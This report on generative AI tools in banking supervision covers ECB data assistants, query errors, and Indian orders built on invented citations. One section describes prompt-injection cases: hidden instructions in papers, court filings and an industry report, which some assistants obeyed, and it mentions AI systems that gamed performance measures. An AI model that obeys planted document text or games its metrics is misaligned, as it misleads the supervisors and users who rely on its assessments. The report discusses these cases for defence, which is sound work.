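Perfect consistency would also make the BIS ranking useless. If a model returned the same list in every run, every finding would have a recurrence of five, whether it was a crucial clause, a trivial detail or a misreading. The fewer random differences between runs, the less recurrence helps to identify doubtful findings. An authority that upgrades its model and sees more findings in the top group should not assume that the findings have become more reliable.

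An authority should use one fixed version for all five runs, since a change halfway through would make the recurrence count meaningless. It should record the version, settings and prompt with each list, and keep the raw output from before the merging step. When it retests its vetted documents before an upgrade, it should examine each finding that only one version returns. If the new version misses a material difference that the old one found, that is a reason to delay the switch, even if the new version finds more in total.

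## Asking questions of supervisory data in plain language: the European Central Bank's tools

The tools described so far work mainly on text, but much of what a supervisor knows about a bank comes from numbers. Banks regularly report their capital, loans and funding, and the figures go into databases. To look up one figure or compare a hundred banks, someone has to write a database query, which takes some programming skill. Generative AI can write the query instead.

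The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area and works with national authorities in the Single Supervisory Mechanism. It keeps its supervisory data in a store called Agora. According to Hoppe (2025), in *Benefits from advanced technology infrastructure in supervision*, Agora brings internal and external data about banks onto one platform and aligns the structure of the data. Supervisors at the ECB and the national authorities can use Agora within their existing access rights.

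In early 2024, users still needed some understanding of programming. In *From data to decisions*, McCaul (2024) described a plan to let supervisors type questions in ordinary language and have a model translate them into scripts that find the data.

The ECB's accounts differ on when plain-language querying became available. In May 2025, Hoppe wrote that users could already "chat" with their data. That October, Machado (2025) said in *Artificial intelligence and supervision* that plain-language access to Agora would come "soon". The ECB's annual report, published in March (ECB, 2026), lists assistants for data queries as available but does not name Agora. Perhaps a limited version came first and a wider release followed over the winter.

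Four other ECB tools deal mostly with documents and news. Athena searches, translates and summarises documents and answers questions about them, citing sources. The ECB upgraded it with LLMs in 2025. Heimdall, in wide use since late 2023, reads the questionnaires that banks submit about proposed board members and flags possible problems. Medusa began as a consistency checker for reports on banks' internal risk models, but by October 2025 it was a tool for searching and reporting on supervisory findings and the resulting measures. Delphi combines market indicators with news. Hoppe described it as unfinished in May 2025, but five months later Machado presented it as a working dashboard that also covered social media.

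The ECB is still expanding its use of AI. In September 2026, iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026) reported that the bank was turning to AI to compare findings and measures across the whole supervisory system.

### Why the database should do the arithmetic

An LLM that answers from memory may give a plausible capital ratio that the bank never reported. Even if the tool supplies the bank's reports, the model still relies on text prediction to find the right figures and calculate the ratio, so it can skip a row or misplace a decimal point. If the model instead writes a database query, the database retrieves the reported figures and calculates the ratio.

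A colleague can also read, save and rerun a query, and it will give the same number on the same data. Machado expects supervision to be more consistent when supervisors ask the same question of the same data and can trace the output. But the same question does not always produce the same query, because the model samples randomly and may choose different data the next day. An authority can reduce this problem by having an expert approve queries for common questions and having the tool reuse them.

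The software should also show the database's result directly. If the model restates the result in a sentence, it can change the number or add an explanation that has no basis in the data, such as a fall in profits.

If the model invents a column name, the database returns an error message, so the mistake is obvious. A query that runs normally but answers a slightly different question from the one asked is more dangerous.

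### A valid query that returns the wrong capital ratio

The bank and figures in this illustration are invented. A supervisor asks, "What was Bank A's capital ratio in mid-2026?" The intended measure is Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1), the highest-quality capital, divided by the risk exposure amount, which weights the bank's exposures by how risky they are. Bank A needs a ratio of at least 12.5%. The database contains these reports:

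| Report | Date | CET1 (billions) | Risk exposure (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole group | 30 June 2026 | €12.0 | €100.0 | 12.0% |
| Parent bank alone | 30 June 2026 | €11.0 | €55.0 | 20.0% |
| Swedish subsidiary alone | 30 June 2026 | 30 kronor | 350 kronor | 8.6% |
| Whole group | 31 March 2026 | €12.9 | €98.0 | 13.2% |

The correct answer is 12.0%, so the bank is short of capital. The model writes this query:

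```
SELECT SUM(cet1) / SUM(risk_exposure)
FROM capital_reports
WHERE bank_group = 'Bank A'
  AND report_date = '2026-06-30'
```

The database adds up all three June reports and returns (12 + 11 + 30) ÷ (100 + 55 + 350), or 10.5%. This counts the parent and the subsidiary twice, since the group report already includes them, and it adds kronor to euros as if they were the same currency. The error is easy to miss because 10.5% is a believable ratio for a bank.

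Suppose a colleague notices the currency problem and converts the kronor at ten to the euro. The query now returns (12 + 11 + 3) ÷ (100 + 55 + 35), or 13.7%. That is further from the truth than the first answer, and the bank now seems to meet its requirement. The query needed one more condition, which would have restricted it to the whole group:

```
  AND scope = 'whole group'
```

Three other small differences would lead to wrong answers that hide the shortfall. If the model took "mid-2026" to mean the latest report that supervisors had by the end of June, it would probably use the March figures and return 13.2%. If it chose the parent bank, it would return 20.0%. It could also read "capital ratio" as the ratio for total capital, which includes AT1 bonds and some other debt. If Bank A's total capital were €15.5 billion, the answer would be 15.5%.

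A question about "the non-performing loan ratio" could refer to different figures depending on the definition. In its annual report, the ECB puts the share of non-performing loans, those that borrowers are failing or unlikely to repay, at 1.9% for the large banks it supervises. A footnote gives 2.2% if cash balances are excluded.

Definitions also change. New EU capital rules altered the calculation of the risk exposure amount from the first quarter of 2025, so a query that compares capital ratios before and after that date will mix the effects of the new rules with changes at the banks. Even the term "euro area banks" can be ambiguous, because the report on 2025 includes Bulgarian banks although Bulgaria adopted the euro only on 1 January 2026.

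An authority can limit such mistakes by giving the model a list of approved measures, such as "CET1 ratio, whole group, in euros", each with a query written by an expert. The model then only has to choose the measure, the bank and the date. It can still choose the wrong ones, but a supervisor can check a name on a list more easily than a formula. However, the list will not cover unusual questions, and supervisors often have no ready-made report for these.

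### Showing what the query did

Machado says that the evidence for an answer should always be "just one click away". This means the cited passage for an answer from a document, and the query and the rows it used for a figure from a database.

A programmer who sees the query may notice that the condition on scope is missing. But McCaul presented the tool as a way for supervisors with no programming experience to find data, and they are the least likely to spot the omission. They need a plain description next to the result, such as "three reports: whole group, parent, subsidiary; currencies: euro, krona; date: 30 June 2026". Ordinary software should produce this description from the query, because an LLM's description may match the supervisor's question instead of what the query did.

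The software can also block some queries. A rule against adding amounts in different currencies would have stopped the first query for Bank A, and a rule against adding a group to its own subsidiaries would have stopped the second. Neither rule would catch the wrong date, because a query about March is legitimate.

The tool should run each query with the access rights of the person who asked, so that it cannot reveal confidential figures to someone not allowed to see them. It should also have read-only access to the data, so that a faulty script cannot change or delete a report.

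These restrictions can themselves cause a wrong answer. Suppose nine banks have capital ratios of 15% and a tenth has 9%. The simple average is 14.4%, but a supervisor without access to the tenth bank's data will get an answer of 15%. The tool should therefore state how many banks the answer covers and whether it left any out, if it can do so without revealing confidential information.

**Data lineage** is the record of where a figure came from and every change made to it. For Bank A's 10.5%, the record would show three submissions, the time each arrived, any currency conversion and the query that combined them. A reviewer could use it to find the double counting within minutes, whereas the memo alone would show only the final figure.

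The database needs version control because banks correct their reports. Suppose Bank A resubmits its June report with CET1 of €11.6 billion instead of €12.0 billion, and risk-weighted assets unchanged at €100 billion. If the database keeps both versions and a query adds them together, it divides €23.6 billion by €200 billion and returns 11.8%, a ratio that appears in neither report. If the database keeps only the corrected version, nobody can later check why an analyst wrote 12.0% in July. The database should keep both versions, use the latest by default and record which version each answer relied on.

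The ECB planned to introduce materiality thresholds for resubmissions in the second half of 2026, according to its *Streamlining supervision, safeguarding resilience* (2025). This should save banks work, but if they no longer have to correct small errors, some known errors will stay in the data. That is reasonable in most cases, but the errors could matter for a bank just above its capital requirement, or for a total that combines many reports with errors in the same direction.

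### Checking reports before anyone queries them

A correct query will still return a wrong answer if the stored figure is wrong. Supervisors therefore check reports when they arrive, usually with **validation rules**. One rule might require that the parts of a bank's risk exposure add up to the total, and another might require that CET1 does not exceed total capital.

The ECB checks banks' data on several platforms. Hoppe describes CASPER, which collects data outside the regular reporting framework and lets banks check their input immediately. The STAR portal, used for stress tests, checks data before submission and then flags unusual values for supervisors. Supervisors also compare the bank's projections with those from their own models and from other banks.

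A check that flags unusual values will miss a wrong figure if it is close to the bank's figure for the previous quarter and to those of its peers. It will also flag a correct figure from a bank in sudden trouble. Supervisors should therefore treat a warning as a reason to ask the bank about the figure, not as evidence that the figure is wrong.

In June 2025, the ECB also began collecting banks' explanations for significant revisions to their regular reports, including the root causes. These explanations can reveal a recurring weakness at a bank that the corrected number alone would not show.

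The ECB reports that known data quality problems persist, mainly because banks misinterpret the reporting requirements, have trouble with their own or their suppliers' software, or make operational and human errors. Validation rules are good at catching typing mistakes but less useful when a bank has misread a definition, because it will probably apply the same misreading throughout the report, and the totals will still add up. If several banks use the same faulty software, comparing their reports may not reveal the error either.

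**Reconciliation** compares figures that should agree in different reports. Every year, the ECB compares some of the figures banks send to supervisors with those in their Pillar 3 disclosures, the information on risk and capital that banks must publish. The ECB says this has substantially improved consistency and quality, and in 2025 it worked on automating the comparison to cover more data.

If the two figures differ, at least one is wrong, or they measure different things. If they agree, both may still be wrong, because banks often produce both from the same internal records. Comparing a figure with a source outside the bank gives stronger evidence. For example, when a bank reports a large loan to another bank, the supervisor can check whether the borrower has reported the same debt.

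### Figures from scans and tables

Some figures arrive in PDFs, slides or scans, especially during inspections. Before anyone can query them, software has to recognise the characters and match each number to its row and column. This step can introduce errors that do not arise in reports submitted in a fixed template.

Suppose a table gives a bank's risk exposure as 80 for credit risk, 8 for market risk and 12 for operational risk, with a total of 100. If the software reads the 80 as 30, the parts add up to 50 and a simple check reveals the mistake. But if it reads last year's column instead of this year's, or misses the words "in thousands" above the table, every figure will be wrong and the parts will still add up to the total.

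Number formats cause similar problems. The figure 1.234 means one thousand two hundred and thirty-four in a German report but slightly more than one in an English one. Accountants often put negative numbers in brackets, so software that drops the brackets turns a loss into a profit.

An authority can store an image of the original cell with each extracted number so that a reviewer can quickly compare them. The image should include the row label, column heading and unit, because a correctly read number can still come from the wrong place. The authority can also extract the table with two different tools and send any disagreements to a person, although both tools may misread a poor scan in the same way.

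If software reads each figure correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has about a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of reading all 60 figures in a table correctly. In the Federal Reserve's comparison, nearly a quarter of the exact figures differed from the vetted ones, even with follow-up. This result is only a rough guide to errors in reading tables, because the tool used a 2024 model and also had to find the right passage.

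The safest way to avoid extraction errors is to collect the data in a structured form from the start. For inspections of loan portfolios, banks submit files with details of individual loans through an ECB portal, so nobody has to copy the figures from a PDF. The ECB's software then transfers the data to OSICredit, its application for these inspections, and runs further quality checks.

### Testing the tool with known answers

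The ECB's descriptions of its data assistants give no error rate for the queries, but an authority can measure accuracy with a fixed set of questions. An expert writes a correct query for each question, and software checks whether the model's query returns the same result. Comparing results is better than comparing the wording of the queries, because two different queries can both be right.

The test database should include reports that the model could easily confuse with the right one, such as those for subsidiaries, earlier dates, other currencies and superseded versions. If it contained only Bank A's whole-group report for June, the faulty query would return 12.0% and pass. Some test questions should have no answer in the data, to show whether the tool reports that the answer is missing or returns a figure for something else.

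The questions should also be worded as supervisors would word them. A supervisor in a hurry will write "capital ratio, mid-2026", whereas an expert who writes "CET1 ratio at the highest level of consolidation on 30 June 2026" has already removed the ambiguity that caused the error. When a question is ambiguous, the correct response may be to ask what the supervisor means, and the scoring should allow for that.

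Vero's (2024) slides on the ECB's use of AI, *The use of AI technology for banking supervision*, list extensive experiments before deployment, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and prompts prepared with expert help as safeguards against bad answers. Machado adds that every AI use case, even a prototype, must first undergo an internal assessment of operational risk.

In *Encouraging innovation, managing risks*, Montagner (2026) told banks that they could not rely only on initial testing and needed to monitor their AI systems for as long as they used them. Montagner cited AI systems that had scored well on performance measures without doing the task they were meant to do. The same advice applies to a supervisor's own tools, because developers may adjust a tool until it passes a familiar set of questions without making it better at new ones.

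It helps to keep some test questions secret from the developers and to add new ones based on errors that supervisors report. The authority should test again whenever the database structure, a reporting definition or the model changes. It should run the fixed questions on a frozen copy of the data, because a bank's resubmission could otherwise change the right answer and make a correct query appear to fail. After a change in definitions, an expert also has to review the expected answers.

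These demands may slow the release of new tools. Central Banking's *AI 'toys' must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (November 2026) describes how authorities struggle to balance agility with strong data and governance structures. A tool that helps a supervisor find the right table can go into use with fewer tests than one whose figures go straight into a decision on a bank's capital.

### A false figure that passes every check

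None of these checks can detect a figure that was already false when the bank reported it, if it is well formed and consistent with the rest of the data. Suppose Bank A reports CET1 of €12.0 billion and a risk exposure amount of €100 billion, but has not recorded a €1.5 billion loss on worthless loans. Ignoring tax, its true CET1 is €10.5 billion. If the loans counted in full towards the risk exposure amount, removing them would leave €98.5 billion, and the true ratio would be about 10.7% instead of the reported 12%.

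The reported ratio is still 12.0%. The totals add up, the published disclosures contain the same figures, and the ratio is close to those of other banks. Data lineage traces the ratio to a genuine submission that nobody has altered since. A correct query will return 12.0%, and so will the expert's query in a test. The supervisor can find the error only with evidence from outside the reported data.

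The bank's written explanations may not provide that evidence, because they can rest on the same mistaken view of the loans. AI can make them more persuasive without making them more accurate. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), 85% of the banks it supervises use generative AI. Machado warns that AI could end up assessing AI while the real risks remain hidden, and recommends that supervisors sample raw data, compare what banks tell them with independent indicators and question anything that looks too neat.

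For loans, sampling raw data means opening the credit files. In the inspections Hoppe describes, supervisors review files loan by loan, and OSICredit can help them choose which to examine. If a bank has misreported 2% of its loans, a random sample of 100 has an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If it has misreported 0.5%, the chance is 39%. The inspector must then recognise the problem from the borrower's accounts, payment history or collateral, and may miss it if those documents are also false.

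## Company filings written to influence machine readers

Supervised firms write many of the documents that supervisors' AI tools analyse, and they benefit when those tools produce favourable results. A bank can skew the results through its choice of wording, even if every figure it reports is accurate. Companies were adapting their filings to software well before ChatGPT existed.

### Fewer negative words after 2011

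The main evidence comes from *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), which covers 324,607 annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2004 to 2016. The SEC's logs showed which internet addresses had downloaded each report. The researchers counted an address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in one day. By this measure, machines made 39% of downloads in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Five of the ten investment firms with the most machine downloads were hedge funds that trade on computer models.

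The researchers used machine downloads of a company's reports over roughly the previous year to estimate how many machine readers it could expect. Companies with more expected machine readers filed reports that were easier for software to process, for instance with clearly marked tables. Other downloads showed no such link. This adaptation is welcome, and the SEC (2026) argues that machine-readable filings make information cheaper for investors to process.

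Changes in tone are more worrying. Software of that period often judged tone by counting words from a list. The standard list of negative words came from a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list for financial documents that left out words such as "liability", which are neutral in accounts, and it became the leading list for algorithms.

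If companies were writing for those algorithms, the ones with many machine readers should have begun to avoid the words on the new list after 2011, but not the words on the old one. Cao and colleagues tested this with a regression that, in simplified form, was

negative words = β₁ × (machine readership × after 2011) + β₂ × machine readership + other factors

Here β₁ measures how much the link between machine readership and negative words changed after the new list came out. For the new list, a one-standard-deviation increase in machine readership went with about one fewer negative word per 1,000, compared with an average of 16. There was no such decrease for the Harvard list.

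The words that became rarer include "restatement", "misstatement", "alleged" and "omitted", all of which a supervisor would want to notice. However, this analysis only compares filings from before 2011 with later ones. The earlier years include the financial crisis, so companies may also have had less bad news to report afterwards.

The timing is good evidence that companies adapted on purpose. Those with the most and the fewest machine readers followed similar trends until 2011 and then diverged. According to the abstract of the published version, *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, the release of the language model BERT in 2018 provided a second test, which supported the same conclusion. The effect was also stronger for companies that needed outside finance or faced less risk of lawsuits, which fits with companies deliberately weighing benefits against risks.

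But the researchers did not observe anyone choosing the words. Loughran and McDonald had also shown that share prices reacted to such words, so managers may have avoided them partly because of how human investors would react. The study found an average tendency, which cannot show that any particular company meant to mislead. A company can also replace a negative word without making a false statement.

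Machine readers may even make some reporting more honest. In *Machine Readership and Financial Reporting Decisions*, Cao, Liang and Moon argue that machine readership could leave managers less room to shape the figures in financial statements, because financial statements are easier to verify than tone.

### Writing for language models

Avoiding listed words should work less well against an LLM than against software that counts them. Suppose a company changes "a misstatement led to a restatement of our 2024 accounts" to "we updated our 2024 accounts to correct an error". This removes both listed words, "misstatement" and "restatement", but an LLM would probably recognise that the two sentences describe the same event.

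Companies can get advice on writing for LLMs. The filing-services company DFIN published *Tailoring Shareholder Materials for AI and Large Language Models* (April 2026), and IR Impact's *How can IROs increase annual report visibility in generative AI?* (2026) addresses investor-relations officers. Helping a model find verified figures is legitimate. More troublingly, Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down bad news. It does not name the companies.

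The same article describes a class taught by Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago. Students rearrange a company's annual report, without rewriting its content, to try to get a more favourable response from an LLM. This can work because some models give less weight to the middle of a long document. Other students then try to undo the bias.

A model may find a disclosure in a footnote when asked about it directly, but not take it into account when making a judgement. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) draws this distinction and points out that standard reading tests do not detect the gap. A supervisor should therefore ask a tool about each known risk separately, because the tool may not use the footnote when asked a general question, such as whether a bank looks sound.

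*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting academic papers without changing their scientific content raised AI peer reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The edits tested in *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) included rewriting abstracts and expanding lists of contributions, which are normal parts of academic writing. A supervisor would have similar trouble telling good drafting of a recovery plan from manipulation.

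A model can also adopt a judgement stated in the text it reads. In an example from *Fin-Bias* (2026), a Llama 3 model repeated the investment rating in an analyst's report, but gave a different rating when the researchers removed the analyst's rating from the text. A bank that repeatedly calls its capital position "strong" might influence a supervisor's tool in the same way, though the example does not test this.

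It is hard to measure how often companies write filings to influence machine readers. In *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025), Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University describes using ChatGPT and Gemini to score 80 management discussions from 20 large American companies for machine-oriented writing. The scores rose steadily from 2021 to 2024. But features such as structured formatting and a consistent tone raise the scores, and these are also signs of careful editing.

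Bar-Hava's second score, for possible manipulation, was higher at companies with weak results, partly because upbeat language despite poor results itself raises the score. Neither score is good evidence of intent, but a high one could be a reason to read a filing more closely.

Companies can also mislead a tool by writing a lot about a subject while revealing little. According to *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026), passages about AI in SEC filings grew about sixfold from 2017–2022 to 2023–2025, while passages describing AI in use grew about threefold. A supervisor who estimated adoption by counting mentions would overstate its growth.

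A company can also leave information out. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu predicts that AI readers will lead companies to withhold more of the information they aren't required to disclose. One reason is that the AI can fabricate the missing information, which hides the omission.

### How a document can give a model instructions

Prompt injection is text in a document that a model treats as an instruction instead of as material to analyse. It is possible because an LLM receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text. A supervisor's prompt might begin with "check this plan against the following requirements" and continue with the plan. The model predicts its answer from all of this text, and nothing guarantees that it will follow only the supervisor's instruction.

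A PDF can contain instructions that software extracts but a reader cannot see on the page. In *Are We Reading the Same Brief?*, Schlegel, a judge in Louisiana, warned that such instructions in a court filing could "skew a compliance check". Many supervisory tools also perform this kind of check.

The best-documented cases of text written to influence machine readers are in academic papers. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, quotes a report of 17 such papers with lead authors at 14 institutions. Some of the papers contained instructions for AI readers to "give a positive review only". *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) puts the number at 18 in July 2025. The true number may be higher, because the search looked for particular phrases and authors could have removed the instructions before publication.

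One defence of hiding instructions in manuscripts is that they were traps for reviewers who used AI against the rules. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts* rejects this defence because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. In controlled studies cited by *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, hidden instructions led AI reviewers to give higher ratings and report fewer weaknesses.

In 2026, hidden instructions also appeared in documents addressed to public authorities. In May, a Brazilian labour court sanctioned two lawyers over a petition with invisible text aimed at the court's AI tools, according to Kilpatrick's *Prompt Injection Hacking*. In August, a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant whose motions contained instructions for any AI reviewing them to agree with the litigant's arguments. Ifrah Law's *In the Age of AI, Litigators Must Read Between the Lines* notes that the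 litigant only assumed AI would read them.

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a hidden instruction in a company's securities filing or in a report to a financial supervisor. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because reports to supervisors are usually confidential and hidden instructions are easy to miss.

The closest known case is an industry report on tokenised bank deposits, which are deposits recorded as digital tokens. Turrin, in *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack*, describes hidden text in the report that instructed AI tools to recommend its publisher, RWA.io. When Turrin asked four assistants for the leading source in the field, three named RWA.io, although one, Claude, also warned that the file contained hidden instructions.

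Turrin did not ask the assistants the same question about a copy of the report without the inserted text, so some of them might have named its publisher anyway. RWA.io's chief executive said the company had not known about the text and was trying to find its source. Turrin suspects an outside editor or designer added it. A supervisor that finds such text in a bank's submission may also struggle to find out who added it.

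### Keeping hidden text away from the model

The most direct defence is to compare what a person sees with what the software extracts. A program turns each page into an image, reads the image with optical character recognition and compares the result with the text stored in the file. Any stored sentence missing from the image is suspicious. A researcher in South Korea found the hidden text in the tokenised deposits report in a similar way, by converting the file to text. *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (Bush and Gray, 2026) reports that the Connecticut judge instead noticed odd white space on a printed copy.

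An authority can also give the model only the text recognised from the image. In *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, Thomson Reuters says that its legal assistant CoCounsel works this way and that hidden instructions therefore never reach the model. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but the principle is sound for text that people cannot see. However, character recognition introduces its own errors, and a comparison will flag many of them as suspicious differences.

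Software should not remove all hidden text from a filing, because some of it is legitimate. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) describes how SEC rules adopted in 2018 put machine-readable labels for figures inside the document that people read. Software should keep these labels, send them to the database and withhold other hidden text from the model. It should also save the original file, which may be evidence.

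None of this stops a bank from openly printing an instruction to an LLM in an annex nobody reads, or from arranging its plan to suit the LLM.

### Limiting the damage if the model reads it

Developers can mark where a filing begins and tell the model never to follow instructions after that point. This helps only if the model obeys, and the marks are part of the text it reads. In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Schneier wrote that no AI agent was secure against prompt injection.

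Models have improved since then, but noticing hidden text does not always stop them from acting on it. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a hidden sixth. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but answered the sixth question anyway. The request was harmless, so they might have refused a more suspicious one.

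A supervisor should plant harmless instructions in its own test documents to see how often the tool follows them. If the tool resists all of 30 planted instructions, its failure rate is plausibly no higher than about 10%, by the formula for error-free tests given earlier. But that estimate holds only if the test instructions resemble the ones a firm would use, and a firm can try several versions on a commercial model and file only the one that works best. Cao and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that investor-relations departments were already testing draft disclosures on algorithms in 2020. A defence may therefore stop known attacks much more often than it stops those of a determined bank.

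It is safer to assume that some instructions written into filings will succeed, and to limit what the tool can do in response. Schneier describes an attack in which a document makes an assistant search a user's files for access keys and send them to an outsider. A tool that cannot open other files, send messages or reach the internet cannot do this. The tool should also handle each bank's documents separately, so that text in one bank's plan cannot change the assessment of another. These limits protect the authority's data and systems, but an instruction can still make the tool write a falsely favourable assessment.

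To catch such an assessment, the authority needs evidence the text could not have influenced. It can start by taking figures from the reported data instead of the narrative. Ariel Markelevich, an accounting professor, said in Thomson Reuters' *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* that AI made fewer mistakes when it used XBRL, a format that labels each figure. But the company also supplies the labelled figures, so the authority still needs outside evidence for important ones.

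For claims without figures, the authority can rerun the tool with the sections reordered and the bank's descriptions of itself removed. If the grade changes, someone should read the document in full. The BIS procedure repeats runs on an unchanged document, so every run would include the same planted or slanted text.

### Penalties for manipulation

The court cases show that existing duties can cover hidden instructions. The Connecticut judge found the litigant's conduct incompatible with the good-faith certification that applies to court filings. The Brazilian court fined the two lawyers, according to Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026).

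Financial supervisors can punish firms for false information, but an instruction to an AI tool may contain no false statement about the firm. A clear rule would prohibit any text meant to influence an authority's software without being seen by a human reader. It should also make the firm responsible for everything in the file, whoever put it there, since a bank could otherwise blame a design agency. The rule should apply even if the text has no effect on the supervisor's tool. JetStream's *AI Advisory* reports that lawyers in Brazil were sanctioned for such text even though the court's AI tool had caught and blocked it.

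A penalty deters only people who expect the authority to find the text and who care about the consequences. After being caught, the Connecticut litigant hid more instructions, according to the headline of an article in Masnick and Moody's *Prompt injection stories*. A bank has far more to lose, including its supervisor's trust.

The rule would be much harder to apply to visible wording. A bank that puts its good news first, or writes "decreased" instead of "declined", may be trying to influence a tool or may just be writing for its shareholders.

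## Indian tax, customs and insolvency orders that cited invented cases

False statements can enter official decisions even when no firm tries to mislead an AI tool. Between August 2024 and December 2025, two tribunals and three tax or customs officers in India issued orders citing court judgments that did not exist or did not support the point at issue. None of them is a financial supervisor, but their orders are relevant because unreliable output became part of binding economic decisions, including a penalty of 4.25 billion rupees (almost $50 million) and the start of insolvency proceedings against a company.

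Indian orders justify their legal conclusions by citing precedents, which are earlier judgments on the same question. A citation gives the names of the parties and the place where the judgment appears in the law reports. For example, "(2018) 16 SCC 228" means page 228 of volume 16 of the *Supreme Court Cases* for 2018. Because the format is fixed, a fabricated citation can easily look like a real one.

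Only one of the officials, a state tax officer in Gujarat, admitted using AI. In the other cases, judges or commentators inferred it from the type of error. The inference is plausible, but people also misquote judgments and cite ones they have not read.

### Buckeye Trust: an order withdrawn after eight days

Buckeye Trust, a private family trust in Bengaluru, received assets worth 6.69 billion rupees from its founder, nearly all of them interests in partnerships. Indian law taxes "shares and securities" received without payment, with an exception for trusts that exist solely for the founder's relatives. The trust argued that a partnership interest was not a share.

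The Income Tax Appellate Tribunal rejected this argument in *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2* (2024), dated 30 December. It reasoned that "shares" could mean portions of anything, including a partnership, and cited four judgments in support. Dhankar (2025), in *Phantom Precedents*, found that two of these were invented. A third combined an invented case name with the citation of a different case, and the fourth was real but irrelevant. Singh (2025) reported in the *Hindustan Times* that none of the four existed.

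A careful reader could have questioned the passage without looking anything up. According to the order, one judgment held that a partner's interest was transferable property and another that it was a valuable right, but neither point makes the interest a share. The order also still contained the drafting note "this para will go at last", so probably nobody had proofread it.

The tribunal withdrew the order on 7 January 2025. The recall notice, reproduced in *Buckeye Trust v. PCIT*, refers to "certain inadvertent errors" and does not mention AI. It states that the tribunal acted on its own initiative but does not explain how the tribunal learned of the errors. TaxGuru's *Phantom Precedents and Real Risk* suggests that several false citations came from one party's written submissions, but gives no evidence.

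The tribunal withdrew the order quickly, but the dispute continued. Dhankar argues that the tribunal had no power to recall the whole order, because the law lets it correct obvious mistakes but not rehear a case. The trust petitioned the Karnataka High Court to stop the same bench from rehearing the case. According to *Buckeye Trust v. Registrar, ITAT*, that petition became pointless once the tribunal's president had assigned the case to other members.

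The new bench took until February 2026 to decide. In the Income Tax Appellate Tribunal's *Buckeye Trust vs. PCIT-2* (2026), the trust lost again, this time because the bench held that the original tax officer had accepted the trust's return without making the necessary enquiries. The bench left the merits to a new assessment. It did not repeat the claim that a partnership interest is a share, which the false citations had supported.

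### Six precedents in an insolvency case

The oldest of the five orders took the longest to correct. In August 2024, the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai allowed Jammu and Kashmir Bank to start insolvency proceedings against Essel Infraprojects, which had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal appointed an insolvency professional and imposed a moratorium. It cited six judgments when it rejected the argument that a corporate restructuring had ended Essel's liability.

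Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. The appeal tribunal dismissed the case in September 2025 and repeated all six citations in its own judgment. Singh then went to the Supreme Court of India, where Singh's lawyer argued that the precedents were fake. The court ordered both sides to leave matters as they were (*Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd*, 2025).

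In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India checked each citation and found that three of the judgments did not exist. Two others were real and correctly cited, but did not contain the paragraphs the tribunal had attributed to them. The last citation led to a judgment between different parties, which did not contain the quoted paragraph either.

The bank stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited these cases and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. On 2 July 2026, 22 months after the first order, the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and sent the bank's application back to the first tribunal for a new decision, preferably within two weeks.

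### Three orders by tax and customs officers

The other three orders date from September to December 2025, well after the press had reported on Buckeye Trust. All three reached the Gujarat High Court.

**Marhabba Overseas.** An officer of the central goods and services tax (GST) cited five judgments in rejecting four of the company's objections. The company's lawyer showed the court that four of the five were wrong, as the text in TaxGuru's *Marhabba Overseas Private Limited Vs Union of India* records:

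- The company complained that the authority had not supplied the documents behind its accusations. The officer cited a real Supreme Court judgment, with the wrong page number, that dealt with how to classify a service.
- On a missing preliminary notice, the officer cited a judgment of the Madras High Court. It was actually from the Jharkhand High Court, which had ruled in the taxpayer's favour.
- On the delay in reopening the investigation, the officer gave a correct citation to a judgment about product classification and refunds.
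- On the short time allowed for a reply, the officer cited a judgment of the Gujarat High Court itself. The judgment was from the Supreme Court and concerned the meaning of a manufacturing process.

The High Court concluded that the officer had apparently followed AI-generated citations without reading the judgments. It granted the company interim relief, said it would consider rules for such officers and set the next hearing for 12 March 2026. Tax Heal's *Judicial Warning* dates this order to 20 February.

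**Vijay Gadiya.** On 8 October 2025, a customs officer in Surat imposed a penalty of 4.25 billion rupees on Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown to pay less duty. The Gujarat High Court dismissed his appeal on 20 January 2026, a month before it criticised the Marhabba order.

Gadiya then told the Supreme Court that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles in the customs order. The judges again checked the sources themselves. In the Supreme Court of India's *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs. Union of India* (2026), they found judgments that did not exist, false citations, and real judgments that did not establish what the officer claimed. The Supreme Court's order does not list them. On 2 September, the court set aside the penalty and the High Court's ruling, and sent the case to a different customs officer of the same rank. It left any disciplinary action to the original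 officer's superiors.

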